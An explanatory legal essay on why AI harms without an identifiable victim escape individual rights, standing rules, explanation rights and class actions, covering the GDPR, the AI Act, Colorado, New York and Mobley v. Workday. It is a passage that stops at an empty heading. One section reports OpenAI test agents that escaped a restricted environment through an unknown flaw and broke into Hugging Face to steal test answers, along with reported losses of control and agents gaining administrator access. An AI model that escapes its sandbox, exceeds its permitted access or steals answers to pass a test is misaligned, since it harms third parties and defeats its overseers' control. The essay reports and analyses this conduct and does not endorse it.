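# Individual rights, private lawsuits and AI risks that have no identifiable victim

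## What does it mean for an AI harm to have no claimant?

Much of the law that protects people from artificial intelligence (AI) systems relies on complaints. Someone who believes a system has wronged them asks for an explanation, appeals against the decision or sues, and a court or an official then decides whether the company behind the system broke the law. Contract, discrimination and accident law work the same way. All of them need an identifiable claimant, meaning a particular person or organisation that the law recognises as wronged and that can bring a claim. Some of the harms that people fear from AI have no such claimant, so nobody can start a case.

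Suppose an employer's software rejects a well-qualified fifty-year-old woman's job application because its developers trained it on the records of younger staff. She may never find out why, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer, but she has lost something definite, she has an employer to blame, and a judge would recognize the kind of case she was bringing. Now suppose a company is training a model that has a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, or that might escape its developers' control. The possible loss is far larger, but during training nobody is ill and nobody can say who would be. Anyone who sued would struggle to explain what the company had done to them in particular.

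### What a claim involves

The rejected applicant could sue the employer herself. This is private enforcement, in which the people or organisations affected bring the claim. An equality agency could also investigate the employer, even if she never complained. This is public enforcement, which is carried out by regulators, prosecutors and attorneys general. Private enforcement costs the state little because the people who were harmed find the violations themselves, but it fails to address a violation when nobody brings a claim.

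A person who does come forward also needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Standing rules prevent people from suing merely because they object to someone else's conduct. United States federal courts apply a strict version, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a resident's suit for lack of standing in September 2025, although he had alleged harm to the whole state's economy, culture and safety.

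The remedy matters too. Damages are money for a loss that has already occurred. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, so it can prevent a loss, but a private claimant usually has to show that the loss would fall on them. Damages can also prevent harm indirectly, because a company has a reason to take care if it expects to be sued and to have the money to pay.

Who enforces the law does not determine when they act. A regulator may act only after an accident, while a neighbour may get an injunction before a factory opens. Rules that require a company to test a product before selling it apply earliest, and they don't depend on there being a victim.

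### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that European Union law deals with AI mainly through private enforcement, and that this leaves out a category of harm. She defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and asks whose interest it is.

Her main example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the system leads to discrimination against one man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the total of such harms across a group, most of whose members may be strangers to each other. Societal harm is damage to an interest that society holds at large. Everybody, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans their face, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. The system can damage that interest even for people who never suffer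 discrimination themselves.

Smuha argues that individual and collective harms don't add up to societal harm, however many victims there are, partly because societal harm reaches people who never had any contact with the AI system. For example, officials who rely on AI tools they cannot check may damage the integrity of the justice system, in which even people who never go to court have an interest. Smuha also points to the limits of consent. A person can agree to give an app her data, which settles the matter for her own rights, but a political campaign may then use what it learned from her to manipulate someone else, and she had no power to consent on behalf of the electorate.

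A single use of a manipulative or opaque system may do almost no harm. The damage accumulates as many organisations use such systems many times over years, so at any given moment the provable individual losses might add up to almost nothing even though the societal harm is well under way.

Philosophically, it seems fair to object that an interest everyone holds is still a sum of individual interests. This changes little in law, because each person's share is the same and courts usually expect claimants to show how their loss differs from other people's.

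The barrier is not absolute. Smuha herself cites the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which the claimants successfully used individual human rights against a societal problem, climate change. She doubts this will work reliably, since courts typically still ask for proof of individual harm, and she looks to environmental law for remedies that don't need such proof.

Her examples all concern things that erode gradually, such as equality, democracy and the rule of law. A pandemic, in her terms, would cause a vast amount of individual harm, with an identifiable victim for every death, as well as societal harm. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless puts both kinds of danger in one category, "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble lists weapons development and loss of human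 control alongside bias and disinformation (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*).

Uuk and his co-authors reviewed 86 academic papers on such risks and sorted them into 13 categories. They concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. That describes the loss of public trust quite well. It describes an engineered pandemic badly, and the difference decides which legal tools could work. (The review is a catalogue of what academics have discussed; its compilers did not judge how likely any of the risks are.)

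### Four reasons why the claimant is missing

The simplest reason an AI harm may have no claimant is that it has not happened yet. This is normally true of catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or injures very many people or does more damage than any company could pay for. Until the event, people are in danger but have not been harmed, and nobody knows which of them would be. Slow societal harm has a weaker form of the same problem. It may already have begun, but its effects show up late, and by then it is hard to prove which system caused them.

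Sometimes each person's share of the harm is too small to be worth a claim. If a system costs ten million people five dollars each, the total is fifty million dollars, but no sensible person would sue over five dollars. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. She pairs it with the knowledge gap, meaning that people often don't realise that an AI system has affected them, and if they do, they can rarely show how. Both problems are most serious for slow societal harm.

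The victims of a catastrophe would suffer the gravest losses, but before the event the risk is spread so widely that each person's share is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a one in a thousand chance of killing eight million people, drawn at random from a world population of eight billion. The expected toll is eight thousand deaths, but each living person bears only a one in a million chance of being among the dead, and few people would hire a lawyer over a risk that small.

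A harm can also lack a claimant because it falls on everyone alike, however large it is. A voter may care intensely about a manipulated election and still have lost only what every other voter lost. The same is true of someone exposed to a catastrophe that could strike anywhere. Courts tend to treat such grievances as matters for elections and legislatures.

The remaining reason is that a lawsuit may be impossible or pointless once the harm has happened. Some victims are dead, and although relatives can often claim for a death, a large enough disaster may kill the relatives too. Others are not yet born. The company may also be judgment-proof, which means unable to pay the damages a court would award. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, was early to point out that a harm from AI might be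 too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and that future generations cannot penalise anybody. It added that if a company's ability to pay caps what a disaster can cost it, one might expect the company to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

For these reasons, a catastrophe lacks a useful claimant both beforehand, when nobody has suffered a loss, and afterwards, when there may be no one able to sue or nothing to collect. With slow societal harm, by contrast, the company is usually solvent and the people affected are alive, but they don't notice the harm, don't bother to sue, or can't show that the loss is theirs.

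Whether a harm lacks a claimant is a matter of degree. A disaster that kills fifty people leaves fifty families with strong claims against a firm that can probably pay, and ordinary accident law is designed for such cases. Private claims work less well as the event gets larger, even though the largest events are the ones most worth preventing.

Smuha also describes a separate problem, that of many hands. Several firms build the components of a system, several people in an organisation run it, and many organisations use it, so a victim with a good grievance cannot tell whom to blame. Better rules on who may sue would solve the problem of a missing claimant but not this one, though the two often occur together.

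### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows both a harm with a claimant and a danger without one. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and how the intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. After working through a log of more than 17,000 events, the company's investigators concluded that AI agents (programs that use a model to pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one) had carried out the whole attack. They did not know whose agents these were, and they reported the matter to law enforcement.

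Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, and for the test it had reduced their usual refusals and restricted the test environment's internet access. By its account the models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that ABC News cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

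The intrusion had a victim, and the victim probably had a legal claim. The federal computer-crime statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggested that negligence might apply, because OpenAI had chosen to run models with offensive abilities, with their safety filters off, in an environment that failed to contain them. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was less ready to rule out criminal liability. He asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab.

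eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would take no legal action for the time being and called on lawmakers to update the law instead. The choice was his to make, and it stopped private enforcement by the injured party.

Even if he had sued, the claim would have been limited. Schneier noted that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test itself. Damages would have covered things like rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and paying investigators. But people were alarmed that a developer had lost control of its own agents, and that more capable ones might do worse. Hospitals and power companies whose systems the agents never touched faced that danger as much as Hugging Face did, so an award that fully compensated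 Hugging Face would not have accounted for it.

Others have since gone to court. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in a California state court. It asked for an injunction but no damages, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing. These are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. On some of these occasions, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported. If that is right, OpenAI was both the party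 wronged and the party responsible, so it was not going to sue.

### Why the question divides people

People who put AI's present harms first tend to read an event like this differently from people who put catastrophic risks first, in good part because it has no claimant. If your concern is the rejected job applicant, the victims already exist and the law serves them badly. Better rights, better information and cheaper lawsuits would help them now. Talk about machines escaping control can then seem to help the company, because it moves attention from what the company did to what its product might become. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, argues in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that "machines gone rogue" is the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Critics made a similar complaint when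 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as having formed "civilizations". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that OpenAI's accountability should stay in view, but argues that many more people ought to be extremely concerned about what the attack portends.

Stronger rights for applicants are welcome, but they do not make a pandemic less likely, because no applicant will ever bring a complaint about one. Askell and colleagues argued that if AI progress comes in sudden leaps, safeguards that act in advance may work better than liability, because a company can be held responsible for an accident only if the accident is not catastrophic.

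This dispute is partly about how likely a catastrophe is, which no theory of standing will settle, and partly about what counts as a wrong. People who think the law exists to repair injuries will find it strange to litigate a risk with no victim, while those who think it exists to govern dangerous conduct will see no need to look for one. The two sides are less clearly divided than the dispute suggests, though. Smuha writes about discrimination and elections, but her complaint about individual rights is very nearly the one made by people worried about pandemics.

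Bonta fits neither camp. He dismissed the "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Yet his suit concerns a continuing danger to the public, and he did not need Hugging Face's permission to bring it. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

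## What can someone do with a right to an explanation or to contest a decision?

The rejected job applicant can do little until she finds out that software turned her down, and roughly why. Lawmakers have responded with two kinds of rights. A right to an explanation lets people learn how an automated system contributed to a decision about them, and a right to contest lets them challenge the decision and have someone review it. Neither brings in any money by itself, but nobody can dispute a decision they don't know about, so a claimant needs these rights before doing almost anything else. Both also assume that someone has made a decision about a particular person, so they can help the rejected applicant but are of almost no use in a catastrophe.

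### Credit scores and the European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the best-developed version of these rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still at least bring in a human on request, hear the person's point of view and let them contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

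Two disputes about credit scores settled much of what these rights mean. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it sent her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. If this second argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would have been exempt and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

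The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) rejected the argument. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The score met all three conditions, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. People can therefore use the right against both the company that calculates a decisive score and the company that acts on it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) points out, the ban then applies whether or not any individual invokes it, so a regulator need not wait for a complaint, though the ban still covers only decisions about individuals.

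The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a smaller loss. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. Yet the information the firm then gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not properly explained the assessment. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it, even though the firm had told her nothing more. She sued again, and that case reached the CJEU.

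The judges found that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. Even if its system is complicated, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

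A person also needs a way to check whether an explanation is true, and CK had good reason to worry about this. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK would need the formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months on either side of hers. The CJEU instead held that if a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

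A successful claimant therefore gets an explanation she can understand, a human to argue with and a chance to change the outcome, but she may still not get the phone contract. The GDPR separately provides for compensation and lets some nonprofit bodies act for groups of people. The process can also take years. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, while CK waited more than five years after a court had agreed with her.

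### The AI Act's two rights

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation that uses an AI system (a "deployer") bases a decision on output from one of the "high-risk" systems that the Act lists, such as tools for hiring or assessing credit. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. But it excludes systems that run critical infrastructure such as power and water, which are probably the high-risk systems most likely to cause a mass accident.

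Article 85 is more promising for harms without a claimant, because the person complaining need not have suffered anything. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The benefit to them is modest, since the authority simply takes the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, OQ could ask a court for a full review of her regulator's decision, but Article 85 itself contains no such guarantee. According to a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, the Act repeatedly describes risks to groups of people but creates no special rule on who may sue on behalf of those groups. It relies on public authorities, individual complaints and existing consumer law.

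In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which weakens both rights without repealing either. The delayed duties would have made companies keep the documentation and logs that a deployer needs to explain a hiring tool. An Article 85 complaint requires a breach of a rule that already applies, so for now a person could use one against a practice that the Act bans outright, but not against a hiring tool that lacks the required human oversight. It is also doubtful whether a person can insist on an Article 86 explanation while the rules for high-risk systems are on hold.

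### Colorado replaces duties with notices

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the law covered all "high risk" systems and gave companies an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* lists among the law's most burdensome requirements. These duties would have applied even if no consumer ever complained.

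They never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department went to court over the law, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original was due to take effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

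The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's 2024 law, applies when a system that processes personal data materially influences a decision about a consumer in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the 2024 law covered output that could alter a decision, while the new law covers only output that actually affects it.

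The company using the system must give notice beforehand, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the company has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the system's name and version and the types of personal data it used. The consumer can have factual errors corrected, but not the score or prediction itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the system, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells her so.

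If the company ignores her, she cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must first give the company sixty days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a summary of a nearly final version of the law. She keeps any discrimination claim she had before. The new duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could delay them.

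The rewrite therefore moved much of the work from companies to consumers. The 2024 law would have required an employer to check its hiring tool for bias. Under the new law, the employer tells applicants that it uses a tool, and applicants must suspect any bias themselves.

### How often do people use these rights?

The best numbers come from New York City, where Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless someone has audited the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Anyone can report a violation to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023 and describes the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

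The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined that enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but the post also reports other signs of weak enforcement. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group. Only three of the investigators' twelve test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

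There were only two complaints in a city of eight million people, and it seems much more likely that applicants didn't know they had anything to complain about than that employers were behaving well. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that job applicants are often unaware when AI tools screen them, particularly when employers don't disclose it. The post adds that the department struggled to identify employers who broke the law by staying silent. Applicants rely on the notices to know when they can complain, so an employer who skips the notice also avoids most of the risk of a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the numbers may improve.

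Even if Local Law 144 were perfectly enforced, it would not help the fifty-year-old applicant much. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that the audits measure bias only by race and gender, so a tool that rejects older candidates could pass.

People may have fewer options when dealing with a government. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. They asked what a person could do if the state's own AI system affected a decision about them. As of 8 September 2026, they found no instrument in effect that created an AI-specific right to challenge or correct such a decision. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document disclaims any enforceable right, so someone who never receives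 the notice has no claim to it.

A person refused benefits in North Carolina can still see the case file and appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. But Gaikwad and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't know AI was involved has little reason to raise it. At the federal level, a 2024 memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

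North Carolina plans to do more, including telling benefits applicants about AI by March 2027, but so far these plans are recommendations. One council member told the researchers that "the strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates".

### One test for every trigger

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus more transmissible, and its advice helps. Months later there is an outbreak. Could anyone have used one of these rights to prevent it?

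| Right | What it needs | What goes wrong in the pathogen case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An automated decision with a serious effect on a person | The model decides nothing about the future victims and does not use their personal data to assess them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | No deployer has made a decision about anyone, and answering questions about biology is not on the list |
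| AI Act, Article 85 | Grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | Needs no victim, but the complainant must know of a breach and can only prompt an authority to look |
| Colorado's 2026 law | An unfavourable decision about a consumer in a listed field | There is no such decision, and the law exempts most general chatbots |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An employer's use of a hiring or promotion tool | Nobody is hiring |

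Better drafting would not fix most of these failures, because each right exists to let a person correct a decision about themselves. Some of the future victims' names might well appear in the model's training data, but nobody used that data to judge them. The relatives of the dead would not gain these rights after the outbreak either, because a pandemic is not a decision that a company made about them.

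The person making the virus is the only one in the story who comes close to having either right. His conversations with the chatbot are his personal data, so in Europe he could ask to see them. If the company's monitoring software automatically closed his account, he might argue that Article 22 of the GDPR entitled him to a human review. He might well lose, since it is debatable whether losing access to a chatbot affects him significantly enough, but the people he is endangering could not make the argument at all.

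Colorado's exemption covers technology that answers people's questions in natural language, provided that nobody markets it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The exemption is sensible in a law about decisions. The 2024 version would not have dealt any better with an assistant that helps someone make a virus, because its main duty concerned discrimination, and an assistant can give that help without discriminating against anyone.

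Article 85 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering risks with no identifiable victim, because the person complaining doesn't need to have suffered a loss. An advocacy group could complain as soon as it learned of a breach. However, these complaints go to national authorities, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The group would also need information about the model's behaviour that the company had probably not published.

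These rights help only slightly more with slow societal harms. Colorado's law excludes advertising, search and content moderation from its definition of a consequential decision, so the manipulated voter in Smuha's example would get no notice or review.

### Do the records help anyway?

Defenders of these rights reply, with good reason, that a right can change how a company behaves even if hardly anyone uses it. A company that may have to explain any decision has to know how its system makes decisions. Under the CJEU's ruling, a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions, so a lender that cannot explain its model has a reason not to use it. In Colorado, developers must document a system's known limitations and known harmful uses. Both developers and the companies that use their systems must keep records, which can include version numbers and logs of changes,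 for at least three years. Investigators need such records after any accident, as Hugging Face's did in July.

This is a real benefit, and it doesn't depend on a complaint. But the records mostly cover things like which version of a tool ranked which applicant. Someone worried about a pathogen wants to know what the model can do in biology, how easily a user can get round its refusals, and who inside the company knew. Colorado's law also doesn't count a company as a developer if it builds a system for research or internal purposes and doesn't offer it to others for consequential decisions. A company could therefore train and test a dangerous model for months without creating any records under this law.

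If the company later sold the same model for screening job applicants, its statement of known harmful uses might have to mention those in biology. But the statement goes to the employers who buy the tool, and they are unlikely to act on it. Good record-keeping may spread from one part of a company to another, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Solove's objection

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, has a more general complaint about rights of this sort, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy*. He argues that privacy is about power, and that giving individuals rights against companies that hold data on everybody does not close the gap in power between them. Hundreds of companies hold data on a typical person. She would have to send each of them a separate request for each right, and then start again, because the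 companies never stop collecting. She also lacks the expertise to judge the risks, which change as a company learns more about her. If she succeeds, usually one company changes one record once, and it can still draw inferences about her from other people's data.

Solove concedes that rights sometimes force companies to improve, and CK's case suggests that this effect may matter more than he allows. A right that few people exercise can still be valuable if one of them persists and a high court takes the case. CK's dispute about a €10 phone contract ended a national rule that had shielded trade secrets and established a right that anyone in the EU can now use. Even thousands of requests to Dun & Bradstreet would probably not have done as much.

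But it does need that one person, such as CK, who had been refused. An engineered pandemic has no equivalent of CK, so there is no test case and no precedent for others to use. Solove's arithmetic about hundreds of companies applies to a right that is too weak, but in the pathogen case there is no right for anyone to exercise.

His remedy fits that case better than the rights do. He wants companies to take more responsibility for the quality of their data and regulators to enforce this proactively, with the individual's right to correct a record as an occasional backstop. The same arrangement could govern what a model will help people do, because a regulator can inspect a company without first finding someone it has harmed. Colorado's 2024 law would have placed a broadly similar duty on companies regarding discrimination, but the state repealed it before it applied to anyone.

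## How far do discrimination claims and class actions reach?

The fifty-year-old applicant may never get a useful explanation from the employer that turned her down. In one type of case under American discrimination law, she doesn't need one, because her lawyers can compare outcomes for thousands of older and younger applicants. If the gap is large enough, the company has to justify it.

### Proving discrimination with statistics

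Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of her age, race or sex, as when an employer does so. A practice that looks neutral has a disparate impact if it puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. Claims of disparate impact are well suited to cases about software, since there may be no manager whose motives a lawyer could question.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 2,000 people for similar jobs, with these results:

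| Applicants | Number | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under forty | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Forty and over | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The older group's rate is three-fifths of the younger group's. Federal guidelines on race and sex discrimination treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. Lawyers also check whether chance could explain the gap. This gap is about nine standard deviations from what an even-handed tool would produce, and courts generally start to become suspicious at two or three. With only twenty people in each group, the same rates would mean ten recommendations against six, which could easily be chance, so the evidence only appears when somebody looks at many applicants together.

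The tool didn't recommend 700 of the older applicants. If the two groups were equally qualified, a fair tool would have recommended about 500 older applicants instead of 300, so roughly 200 of the 700 missed a recommendation because of the bias. The other 500 would have missed out anyway. Each of the 700 therefore has about a 29% chance of being among the 200. In an ordinary damages claim, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss, so each of the 700 would fail, even though the tool almost certainly deprived about 200 of them of a recommendation.

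The company can still win by justifying the practice. If the gap concerns race or sex, the company must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the gap concerns age, the company must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of this theory against AI is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. The software processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications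 and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

Workday never refused Mobley a job, so he had to explain why it should answer for the refusals. Judge Lin accepted that, on his account, employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools. By contrast, she said, Workday would not be liable if an employer used its software like a spreadsheet, sorting applicants by age and ignoring everyone above a cutoff.

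In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers everyone aged forty or over who has applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday objected that these people had too little in common, because some were unqualified for some of the jobs, some had left clues to their age off their applications, and some had received interviews. Judge Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a single question with the same answer for all of them. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants seeking an injunction need not show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could affect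 any claim for damages.

Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period and that the court might be inviting claims from hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin doubted the estimate and held that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, since the decision's only direct effect was to let lawyers notify possible members of the group. She can still break up the group once she has seen the evidence.

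In June 2026 the judge let claims under California's employment law continue even for people who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs say Workday designed and ran the screening from California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to a later episode of the podcast, they say the gap in rejections is more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

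These figures come from the plaintiffs' experts, and the number of standard deviations measures how unlikely a gap is to be chance, not how big it is. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 41% and 40% would differ by about 14 standard deviations. The judge will need to know the selection rates and whether the experts compared people applying for similar jobs.

On 10 November, Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show the tools were used on them in the same way (Hoff 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). She has not yet ruled, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

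### The federal government steps back

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The brief cited the agency's guidance on checking AI tools for unequal effects. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

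In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC then moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. But the order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims in age cases since 2005, so Mobley can proceed without the EEOC. State agencies can also enforce their own laws.

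One advantage of private enforcement is that a president can tell a regulator to stop bringing a type of case but cannot tell a plaintiff like Mobley to drop his. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age. Those rulings do not bind Judge Lin in California, though the Supreme Court might one day have to settle the disagreement.

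### Making small claims worth bringing

Testing a hiring algorithm takes expert witnesses, access to the company's data and probably a long fight over trade secrets. Suppose this costs $500,000 and one applicant's claim is worth $40,000. No sensible lawyer would take the case, however strong the evidence. If 1,000 applicants share the cost, each pays $500. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs in Mobley's case also argue that expense and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic.

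A class action reaches more people than a collective action because, in a case about money, people who fit the class description are normally included unless they opt out. A judge must first certify the class. Under the federal rules, the class must be too large for its members to join the case individually, and they must share a question whose answer helps to resolve everyone's claim. The people leading the case must have claims typical of the rest and represent them fairly. If the class wants damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives.

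Most arguments about AI class actions concern whether the class members' claims raise shared questions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who said Walmart had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and the majority saw nothing that tied the decisions together. If Walmart had used one algorithm for everybody, the women could have argued that the algorithm tied them together. Replacing thousands of managers with an algorithm can therefore make a company easier to sue.

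AI can also make class actions harder. A misleading web page gives every customer the same false statement, but a chatbot may mislead a million customers in a million different conversations, and a judge may conclude that each conversation must be examined separately. Political messages tailored to each voter would raise the same problem. Legislators can reduce it by making developers liable for design choices that affect everyone, or by banning the use of a biased tool outright, so that nobody has to prove how it affected them individually. Under such rules, however, a company may have to pay people whom its tool never harmed.

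Many companies also have a simpler defence, a clause in their terms of service that requires customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. American courts generally enforce these clauses, so a person may have given up the right to join a class action when she opened her account.

### What a successful class looks like

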